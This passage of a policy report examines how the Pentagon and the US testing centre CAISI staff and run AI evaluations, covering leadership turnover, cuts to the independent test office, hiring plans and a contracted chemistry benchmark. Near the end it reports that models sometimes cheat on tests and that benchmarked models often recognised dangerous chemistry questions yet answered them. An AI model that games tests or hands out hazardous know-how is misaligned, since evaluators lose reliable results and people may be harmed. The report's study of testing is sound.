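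The office has also changed leaders often. Craig Martell, its first chief, started in 2022, and Radha Plumb replaced him in April 2024, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Department Names New Chief AI Officer*. Douglas Matty held the post in 2025 and left that December to work on the Golden Dome missile-defence programme, DefenseScoop (2025) reported. Mapes filled in until Hegseth chose Cameron Stanley, who came from Amazon Web Services and had earlier run Project Maven, according to CDO Magazine. Stanley knows better than most officials how to get military AI into use. But he was the fourth permanent chief in about four years, and a long testing programme can easily outlast a chief who stays for only a year.

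The Responsible AI Division, the part of the office most concerned with trustworthy AI, is very small. Officials told GAO, for an audit published in October 2026, that the division was supposed to build confidence in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. It had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. According to Bot Mutiny, officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring.

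A council that brings together people working on the subject across the department also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because officials were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that they had problems in those months that the council could have helped with. The council still had no charter setting out how often it should meet. The department agreed to write one and to address the division's staffing needs.

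On 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America, the Pentagon announced that it was renaming the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office to comply with President Trump's order on terminology. Stanley promised that existing programmes would continue without interruption, but the office's website soon named only Stanley and Mapes. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an anonymous source who said that several senior posts were empty and that Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer ran the Maven Smart System. Pentagon spokespeople would not say who was running it.

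That system, which the software company Palantir built, is the Pentagon's main AI platform for combining intelligence and directing operations. An officer who finds that it has misidentified a vehicle needs to know who can order a correction. If the source is right that the post is empty, that is a more serious problem than keeping the holder's name secret, because nobody may have the authority to order the correction.

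### Testing as a "blocker"

Hegseth set the office's current priorities in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He told the office to get the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release, and made suppliers' ability to support this a main criterion for choosing what to buy. One project, GenAI.mil, is meant to give AI models to all three million military and civilian staff. Another, Agent Network, covers AI that helps with anything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.

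Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". The under secretary who oversees the AI office sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and may waive any requirement that is not in law. In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department would treat such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

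In the strategy he also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This has a serious argument behind it, since soldiers can die for lack of a tool that testers are still checking. CSIS describes two Ukrainian volunteers who built a system for spotting camouflaged targets and got it to soldiers at the front within weeks, whereas US military software routinely takes years. The strategy also calls for constant field experiments, with user feedback within days, which is itself a kind of test.

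User feedback reveals common faults quickly, but it is much less likely to reveal a mistake that occurs once in 1,000 cases or a trick that an enemy is saving for a war. The 30-day target makes it harder to look for these. If the division needed a week for laboratory tests and attacks, two weeks for an exercise and ten days for network approval, those steps would take 31 days, leaving no time to fix anything.

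The office also has to measure how quickly projects put AI into use, how much people use it and how it affects their missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the last two. Usage is easy to count but a poor guide to accuracy. Officers may use the convoy planner every night because it saves them three hours, and never learn that it caused a shortage two days later.

### The cut to independent testing

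The services can be too hopeful about systems they have spent years developing. Congress therefore created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to give the defence secretary independent advice on whether equipment works in realistic conditions. The president nominates and the Senate confirms the director, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. DOT&E reported the lack of tests of Cyber Command's combined software.

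On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and no more than one senior executive, and ended its contractor support within seven days. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

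The table shows authorised civilian posts, from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The totals are sums of its figures.

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
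| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the staff before the cut differ. GAO also gives 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The 37 posts missing from the table may have belonged to units that the reorganisation abolished. The Washington Times (2025) counted 94 people, 82 civilians and 12 in uniform. On any of these counts, the office at first lost more than half of its civilian posts and later regained some.

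The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, though some left because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. Staffing fell faster, so the workload rose from about two programmes per civilian post (265 programmes for 126 posts) to nearly four (173 for 45). This is a rough measure, since not everyone in the office assesses programmes.

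Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in unfamiliar fields, and GAO found a particular lack of expertise in electronic warfare. It concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, but did not identify any weapon where this had happened. According to GAO's summary, also called *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the changes streamlined some of the office's processes.

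The most important loss for AI may be one of the abolished units. It handled emerging technologies as well as policy and strategic initiatives, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The cyber unit, by contrast, had recovered nearly all its posts by January 2026. Its staff may be able to judge how an enemy could break into an AI system, but they would not necessarily know whether the system gives good advice about targets.

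Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the cut might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. The services still run their own tests, so a staff shortage at DOT&E does not leave weapons untested, but a second opinion matters most when the organisation giving the first one wants the weapon.

Critics on the House and Senate armed services committees answered Hegseth in a letter of 12 August 2026, which Senator Warren's office (2026) published. They complained that the department had provided no analysis to justify the cut or the promised savings. They also pointed out that the fiscal 2026 defence act requires a budget large enough for the office to do its legal duties. For about two months, the office's staff had been unable to use a central store of test data because a contractor managed it.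 By the end of July, the office had also removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. The reports are one of the few ways outsiders can check whether major weapons work, and the critics want them put back.

The Pentagon can test faster without testing less rigorously. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for modernising the Pentagon's test policies, including bringing testers in earlier, testing in repeated rounds and listening to users throughout. The department agreed fully with seven and partly with five. These changes would suit AI well because testers who are involved early can prepare their laboratory cases before a new model arrives. According to the August letter, the department had not yet acted on any of the recommendations.

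### Who tests the new systems

No single body tests the AI that the Pentagon buys under the January strategy. The Super Intelligence Office provides guidance and much of the Pentagon's access to commercial models. The office, then called the CDAO, signed contracts with leading AI companies in July 2025 (CDAO, 2025). The services, agencies and commands are responsible for applying the guidance to their own systems. Officials reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO.

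The quality of this work probably varies widely. GAO asked ten organisations about one use of AI each. Bot Mutiny reports that nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or taken steps to do so, and that seven had carried out oversight or taken steps to do so. The Air Force said that its suppliers' proprietary models gave it too little information about their data and algorithms. A laboratory score is harder to interpret if testers don't know whether the model saw the test cases during training.

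After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 25 military "power users" began comparing Claude models with their intended replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to *Inside GenAI.mil*, PixelMind AI's summary of a Bloomberg report. Experienced users can judge well whether a model helps them, but they would need other specialists to attack it.

DOT&E does not oversee every new system. Many go through the "middle tier", the fast route to a working prototype. By February 2026 DOT&E oversaw 15 of about 110 of these efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more. Its staff warned that the services could use the fast route to avoid tests the law requires for larger programmes. A subscription to a commercial chatbot looks even less like a traditional weapon programme, so it will probably get no independent operational test unless someone asks for one.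 In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, sees a push for faster adoption "without the rigorous processes" in use since the 1980s.

Congress has tried to create a common standard. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act orders the defence secretary to form a team to assess and oversee AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives a deadline of June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for its framework, which covers performance, testing, security and ethics. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists deadlines of 2028 for assessing major systems and 2030 for closing the team.

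These dates are late for a department that wants each new model within a month. The head of the Super Intelligence Office also leads the team, so the official whom Hegseth judges on speed decides how much testing is enough. DOT&E would be a better choice to lead the assessments if it had more staff who understood AI.

### A workforce the department cannot count

A well-designed test programme still needs people, but GAO reported in December 2023 that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce or the posts that required AI skills. Officials had defined AI work roles but had not marked them in the personnel databases, much as the Army had once failed to track the work roles of its cyber operators.

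In August 2024 the department promised to assign codes to its AI roles by September 2026 and to finish identifying the workforce by March 2027, but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no update. The recommendations were still open in May 2026, and that October GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry them out. The inspector general had also begun a follow-up evaluation of earlier AI recommendations on 29 June, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026).

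GAO had also criticised Pentagon plans for using different names for the same people, such as "digital talent" and "innovation workforce", and Trump's order on terminology adds another name.

A House draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would require civilians in important purchasing jobs to prove that they understand AI, and completing a course would not count as proof, according to *America’s Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* by ARI, an advocacy group. ARI objects that the measure would improve buyers' skills without recruiting more technical staff. More skilled buyers could still help with testing, because they write the contracts, which can require a supplier to give notice of an update or to keep the old version running until testers have finished with the new one.

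### AI officers and executives in uniform

In December 2025 the Army announced a new career field for officers in AI and machine learning, known as 49B, and early in 2026 it invited serving officers to apply for a transfer. The field should make AI specialists easier to find in the personnel system. It also gives an officer who is good at testing models a reason to stay in that work, which many cyber operators lacked when the services moved them to unrelated jobs. But the field starts with officers the Army already has, so at first it will reassign specialists more than it adds new ones.

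The Army also recruited directly from industry. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in an Army Reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. They serve part-time as senior advisers and were exempt from the usual officer training.

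The Army gets advice from executives it could hardly afford to hire. But Palantir and OpenAI sell to the military, and the Army said it would keep the executives away from projects that could benefit their employers. That rule can stop an executive from choosing a contractor, but it works less well for broad advice. An executive who persuades generals to buy commercial software rather than build their own has helped a whole industry, including the executive's own company. AISI has a similar problem with staff on loan, but it publishes many of its results, so outsiders can look for signs of bias, while advice to a general usually stays private. The executives could safely help design tests, provided that other people ran the tests on products from the executives' companies.

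### Cyber Command's own programme

Cyber Command first received dedicated money for AI programmes in 2026. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, its first chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said the command was trying out commercial products while building systems that let operators switch between models. Novotny wants to be able to use the strongest model regardless of who makes it, even "an open-source made-in-China model".

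Being able to switch models protects the command if a supplier withdraws or the government falls out with it, as happened with Anthropic. It also requires more testing, because a model that works safely with one set of hacking tools may misuse another. Chinese models also face a legal obstacle, because Section 1532 of the fiscal 2026 defence act bans the department from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, according to the Congressional Research Service. The defence secretary can waive the ban case by case, for purposes such as research and evaluation, so the command could study such a model more easily than use it routinely.

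Novotny said that existing military rules already cover the danger of hitting hospitals or schools. The command decides what a model must not do and then checks it, "making sure the model is doing what we say". This is a reasonable start, but the command that wants to use the model also judges whether it is safe. Nobody has much experience testing whether an AI agent follows the rules inside an unfamiliar foreign network, where a hospital's server may look like any other.

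Cyber Command was testing different levels of human supervision and had ruled out fully autonomous use. A person who approves every step can stop a bad one, but may take minutes to review a decision the model makes in seconds. Testers would have to measure how often that person notices a mistake at the speed of a real operation, as they would with the officers checking convoy plans.

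## Staffing plans for AI evaluators, tested against the cyber and space record

The Pentagon cannot say how many AI specialists it has, and CAISI, the American testing centre, had only a few dozen staff in the summer of 2026. Several groups have published plans for hiring more. Many of their ideas, including special pay, reservists and scholarships tied to service, come from the armed forces, so the history of Cyber Command and the Space Force gives some idea of how well they might work.

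### What the plans propose

The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated the cost of each of CAISI's tasks. It concluded that $26 million a year would pay for basic evaluations and standards, but the centre would need $84 million to do all its work. The largest item is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. Running the tests and tracking the field would cost $13.7 million. On IFP's assumptions, $84 million would support roughly 180 people, about six times the staff the centre seems to have had in the summer.

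Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood wrote *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* in March 2026 for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump. The paper asks Congress to establish the centre in law and give it $50 million to $100 million a year. It also proposes letting agencies hire up to 20 AI experts outside the usual pay and recruitment rules.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) focuses mainly on the Pentagon and parts of the intelligence community. It proposes a reserve of outside experts who already hold clearances, an AI career track in each military service, a pay system exempt from the federal caps, and graduate scholarships in exchange for a period of government work.

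The government has begun two programmes of its own. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of experts from outside government. The memorandum doesn't specify the reserve's size, pay or budget. ARI objects that the reserve has no dedicated funding or basis in law, so a later administration could easily drop it.

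The other programme is the US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025 to bring in about 1,000 technologists a year, mostly early in their careers, for one or two years. Only 10 people were at work in May 2026 and about 60 in June. By mid-November there were about 500, half the goal for the first group, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). Officials have blamed the slow start on long onboarding procedures and hiring rules that favour military veterans. The Pentagon opened its own branch of the programme (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*).

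OPM finds and assesses Tech Force candidates, but individual agencies hire, clear and pay them. Cyber Command divides the work with the services in a similar way, but a service chief recruits cyber operators for somebody else's command. A Tech Force agency recruits for itself, so it has more reason to choose well. But no agency has to hire anyone. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, an earlier OPM scheme, the Presidential Management Fellows, worked in much the same way, and over ten years about half of its finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which probably put some of them off. Salvador and colleagues propose that Congress spend $50 million to cover a third of each Tech Force fellow's salary.

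### How many people a testing body has to hire

Suppose an evaluation body has 80 productive posts, people stay for two years, and clearance and training take up the first six months. By the formula used earlier for cyber teams, it has to hire about 53 people a year and employ about 107, a quarter of whom are still waiting for clearance or in training. The table shows how these numbers change if people stay for a different length of time or arrive with a clearance. It assumes clearance takes four of the six months, which is within the range of two to six months or more that the Institute for Law & AI gives for an average new employee.

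| Case | Hires a year | Total staff |
|---|---|---|
| Two years in post | 53 | 107 |
| Three years in post | 32 | 96 |
| Two years, already cleared | 44 | 87 |
| Three years, already cleared | 28 | 85 |
| One year in post | 160 | 160 |

Keeping staff for a third year cuts the number of hires needed by 40 per cent. Recruiting people who already have clearances reduces hiring by less, but it means about 19 fewer people on the payroll, which would save nearly $7 million a year at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee. The saving is smaller if recruits can do unclassified work while they wait for clearance, as many at CAISI could. An interim clearance, which lets someone start before the final decision, would have much the same effect.

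The last row shows the risk of relying on Tech Force fellows who serve one-year terms. Each would do only six months of productive work, so the testing body would need three times as many recruits as it would with two-year terms. Even 53 recruits a year is a lot, since the whole federal government had only about 500 Tech Force fellows in November. A House bill would give fellows a faster route into permanent jobs (Newhouse 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*), which is the civilian equivalent of letting cyber operators serve a second tour. The arithmetic is the same, but a civilian agency can't require a fellow to stay, as the military can with an officer.

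Hiring takes time even when money is available. Space Systems Command struggled to hire civilians as fast as it wanted, even though its budget was growing rapidly. CAISSI could probably grow to 180 staff over several years, but a fixed deadline might tempt it to fill posts with whoever was available, much as the services moved the same few experts between cyber teams to meet a milestone.

The Institute for Progress also assumes that most tests will last many years before they need major updates, so their builders can move on to other work. AISI's experience with the Zero Energy cyber range suggests otherwise, because two models beat it the first time AISI tested them. Tests in slower-moving fields may last longer, but a cyber team should probably expect to keep its builders.

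### Special pay

In 2025 the salary cap for most federal technical staff was $195,200, or $250,600 with bonuses. Salvador and colleagues, citing pay data for Anthropic, put median pay for its software engineers above $500,000. Raising 107 people from $195,200 to $500,000 would cost about $33 million a year, more than the administration requested for all of CAISI in fiscal 2027.

In the closest precedent, the military services offered cyber specialists retention bonuses, but officials still had trouble keeping them. ARI cites the Cyber Excepted Service, the personnel system for the Pentagon's cyber civilians, as a model for AI pay. That system shows that Congress is willing to relax pay rules, but ARI gives no evidence that the system improved recruitment or retention.

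Targeted payments to a small number of experts look more promising. Cyber Command's worst shortage was of masters, its most skilled operators, and an AI testing body is likely to be short of people who can design new tests. Paying 20 such experts $500,000 each would cost about $6 million extra. Pay cuts for junior cyber soldiers caused trouble, so a new AI pay scheme should also protect the pay of existing staff.

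Employees of AI companies often hold shares or options that they receive over several years, and conflict-of-interest rules may make them sell or give up some of these before they can evaluate a company's models for the government. Higher salaries would not solve this problem, and weakening the rules would help recruitment but damage trust in the results. The government could instead recruit more from universities, where fewer people hold large stakes in AI companies.

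### Reservists

Salvador and colleagues' version of a reserve would let experts keep their private jobs while working for the government for up to 130 days a year. If 100 reservists each worked 20 days, they would provide about as much labour as nine full-time staff. A reserve can therefore help with an emergency or an unusual question, such as whether a model's advice on a rare pathogen is right, but it cannot replace a permanent team.

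The Space Force plans to keep most of its part-timers out of satellite control rooms. AI evaluation suits part-time work better than satellite control does. A biologist, for example, could spend ten days writing questions and come back three months later to mark the answers.

Conflicts of interest are a bigger problem for AI than for space. If an AI reserve adopted the Army's conflict rule for the technology executives in Detachment 201, an OpenAI employee could not test OpenAI's models, and arguably not a rival's either. In a crisis over a dangerous model, the company that made it would need its best people at the same time as the reserve did. Academics and retired engineers would be easier to use, though some would know less about the newest systems.

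The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* proposes a reserve corps of people who already have clearances, along with contracts that the government arranges before a crisis. It also recommends that agencies list the AI security experts they already employ. Such a list seems a sensible first step, since the Pentagon has had trouble counting its AI workforce and a list would cost much less than a new corps.

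### Scholarships tied to service

ARI models its scholarships on CyberCorps, which pays for students' cybersecurity education in return for government work. ARI argues that the government can compete better with industry for people who are still students, because the pay gap is smallest then.

The closest military precedent is the service that cyber operators owe after their training. A three-year obligation after graduation, like the Navy's and the Air Force's, would keep evaluators at a testing body for a third year, which would sharply reduce the number it has to hire. It might also deter people, as Army officials found with a similar obligation.

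The military can assign a newly trained officer to an open post, but a civilian graduate has to find a vacancy. In autumn 2026 none of CAISSI's teams was hiring, so a scholarship student who owed the government three years of AI testing might have had nowhere to do it. Scholarships also take time. A student who began a two-year degree in 2027 would start work in 2029 and would still need experienced colleagues to learn from.

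OPM's wider recruiting policy has a similar limitation. In August, OPM set a goal that at least a third of hires from outside government be early in their careers (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*). This could help an ageing workforce, but an evaluator also needs people who have trained or attacked advanced models, and few new graduates have done either.

### A separate organisation

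On 21 September 2026, Graham (2026) reported in *Trump floats creating an ‘AI Force’* that the president had compared a possible AI Force to the Space Force. Two weeks later, Trump announced only a task force to coordinate the government's AI work. An AI service modelled on the Space Force would be hard to staff. The Space Force inherited most of its specialists from the Air Force, but the government has no comparable group of AI testers to transfer. A new service could take a few from CAISSI, the NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, but doing so would weaken each of them.

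The Space Force's independence gave space specialists control over their own promotions. ARI's AI career track could do the same for the Pentagon's testers at much lower cost, because testers could specialise without leaving their service. CAISSI would gain less from a career track, since its civilian scientists do not have to rotate between unrelated postings.

The America First proposal to establish CAISSI in law is more modest than a new service and easier to defend. But Cyber Command's nine-year wait for a common pay scheme shows that a legal power can achieve little by itself. Salvador and colleagues want a law partly to stop future administrations from giving the centre diversity work. So far, the interference with its director and publications has come from the current White House, and the law would do little to prevent that unless it protected both.

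### DualChem and contracted testing

The testing body could also reduce hiring by letting a company build the tests. If contractors could replace 20 of the 80 productive posts, it would need 40 recruits a year instead of 53. In October 2026, Scale AI, which builds AI tests for government and private customers, published an example called DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions about laboratory chemistry. The same answer might help a student fix an experiment or help someone make a dangerous substance.

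The government chose chemistry as the test's subject, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI and other government specialists advised on the scope and question types, while Scale built the test under a joint research agreement. Scale then tested more than 30 models. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that they answered about 50 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and that the best scored about 67 per cent. With a model's help, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry improved from about 32 per cent to about 48 per cent. The models often identified questions as potentially dangerous but usually answered them anyway.

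These findings are useful, and CAISSI could hardly have produced them alone with about five people per team. They also became public when the centre had stopped publishing its own evaluations. But the benchmark took 20 months from when Scale signed the agreement in February 2025. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that Scale could "easily" build more tests in other fields. A second benchmark may well be quicker, though companies will probably release several new models before it is ready.

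CAISSI would need its own chemists to judge such a test. They would check a sample of the questions to see whether the official answers are right and whether the topics matter to a real attacker. If 5 per cent of the 600 official answers were wrong, a model that answered those 30 questions correctly would lose marks for them. A statistician should also check the scores. With 600 questions, an average near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points, so a two-point gap between models may be due to chance.

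Someone also has to interpret the 16-point improvement. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* says a dangerous-capability test should measure the risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. An evaluator would therefore ask whether the unaided participants could use textbooks and a search engine. The result for chemistry graduates may also not apply to people without training. The aided participants did about as well as the average model did by itself. If the questions were similar, many participants may have copied the model's answers, and their scores would then show less about whether they could do the work in a laboratory.

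Government staff also need to control some of the test questions. Fenkell stressed that models must never have seen the test, but testing a closed model through its developer's ordinary service sends the questions to that developer. CAISSI could keep a separate set, use it only under strict terms, and compare the results with Scale's. A model that did much better on Scale's older questions might have learned them in training.

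An AI evaluator without the staff to specify and check a test could repeat the mistakes the Space Development Agency made with its satellite and ground contractors, even if it hires a good company. Fenkell himself says the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

Federally funded research centres could do some of the checking. The Federation of American Scientists names several with experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Scale, by contrast, works for private customers, which could include companies whose models it tests. But a research centre might be slower than Scale or have fewer people with recent experience of frontier models, so CAISSI could reasonably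 use both.

### Where the military comparison breaks down

Private companies offer cyber operators more money than the armed forces do, but the gap is wider for the best AI researchers, who can give up several times their government salary, plus shares, to work for the state. A bonus that keeps a sergeant in the Army may make little difference to these researchers. AISI has still recruited more than 100 technical staff without matching industry pay, though the gap may matter more when those staff decide whether to stay.

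An evaluator also depends on the companies it tests for access to their models. Cyber Command studies foreign governments' networks without asking permission, and the Space Force controls its own satellites. The NSA wants access to "all" AI models, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part when discussing the voluntary testing programme in August 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Hiring more testers would not give the agency access to a model that a company refused to share.

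The government does have some influence as a buyer. The June memorandum tells national security agencies to use contract clauses, or other means, to stop suppliers from making major changes to an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies could add a clause that guarantees access for testers. The clause would bind only companies that want government business, but these include several leading developers.

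Cyber teams exist to carry out a commander's decisions, while evaluators must be free to report results their superiors dislike. The Pentagon's independent test office and GAO are therefore better models for this part of the job than Cyber Command. But senior officials may ignore an independent evaluator that has no link to them, as the White House seems to have done with CAISSI in June 2026.

AI models change within months, while the military can take three years to train an operator to work inside foreign networks. An AI tester who trained for that long would learn on systems that were obsolete by the end. This is a good reason to hire people who already have the skills and to keep training short. But cyber operators' targets also change with every software update, and the operators rely on knowledge that outlasts any one tool. Similarly, a tester's grasp of statistics, chemistry or experimental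 design should stay useful through many generations of models.

AI can also do part of the testing, an option the planners of the Cyber Mission Force did not have in 2012. AISI has already used models to search its own research platform for weaknesses. If AI could do half the work of the 80-post body, 40 productive posts would be enough, and the body would need only 53 staff and 27 recruits a year.

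Evaluators would still have to check the AI's work. A model that marks another model's answers may share its blind spots, or come from the same company. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists research on automated scoring among the centre's projects. Models sometimes cheat on tests, and the Institute for Progress notes that testers may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to tell whether it really solved a problem. AI will probably save the most time on routine tests and the least on disputed results. A testing body could then manage with fewer people, but a larger share of them would have to be senior experts, who are the hardest to recruit.
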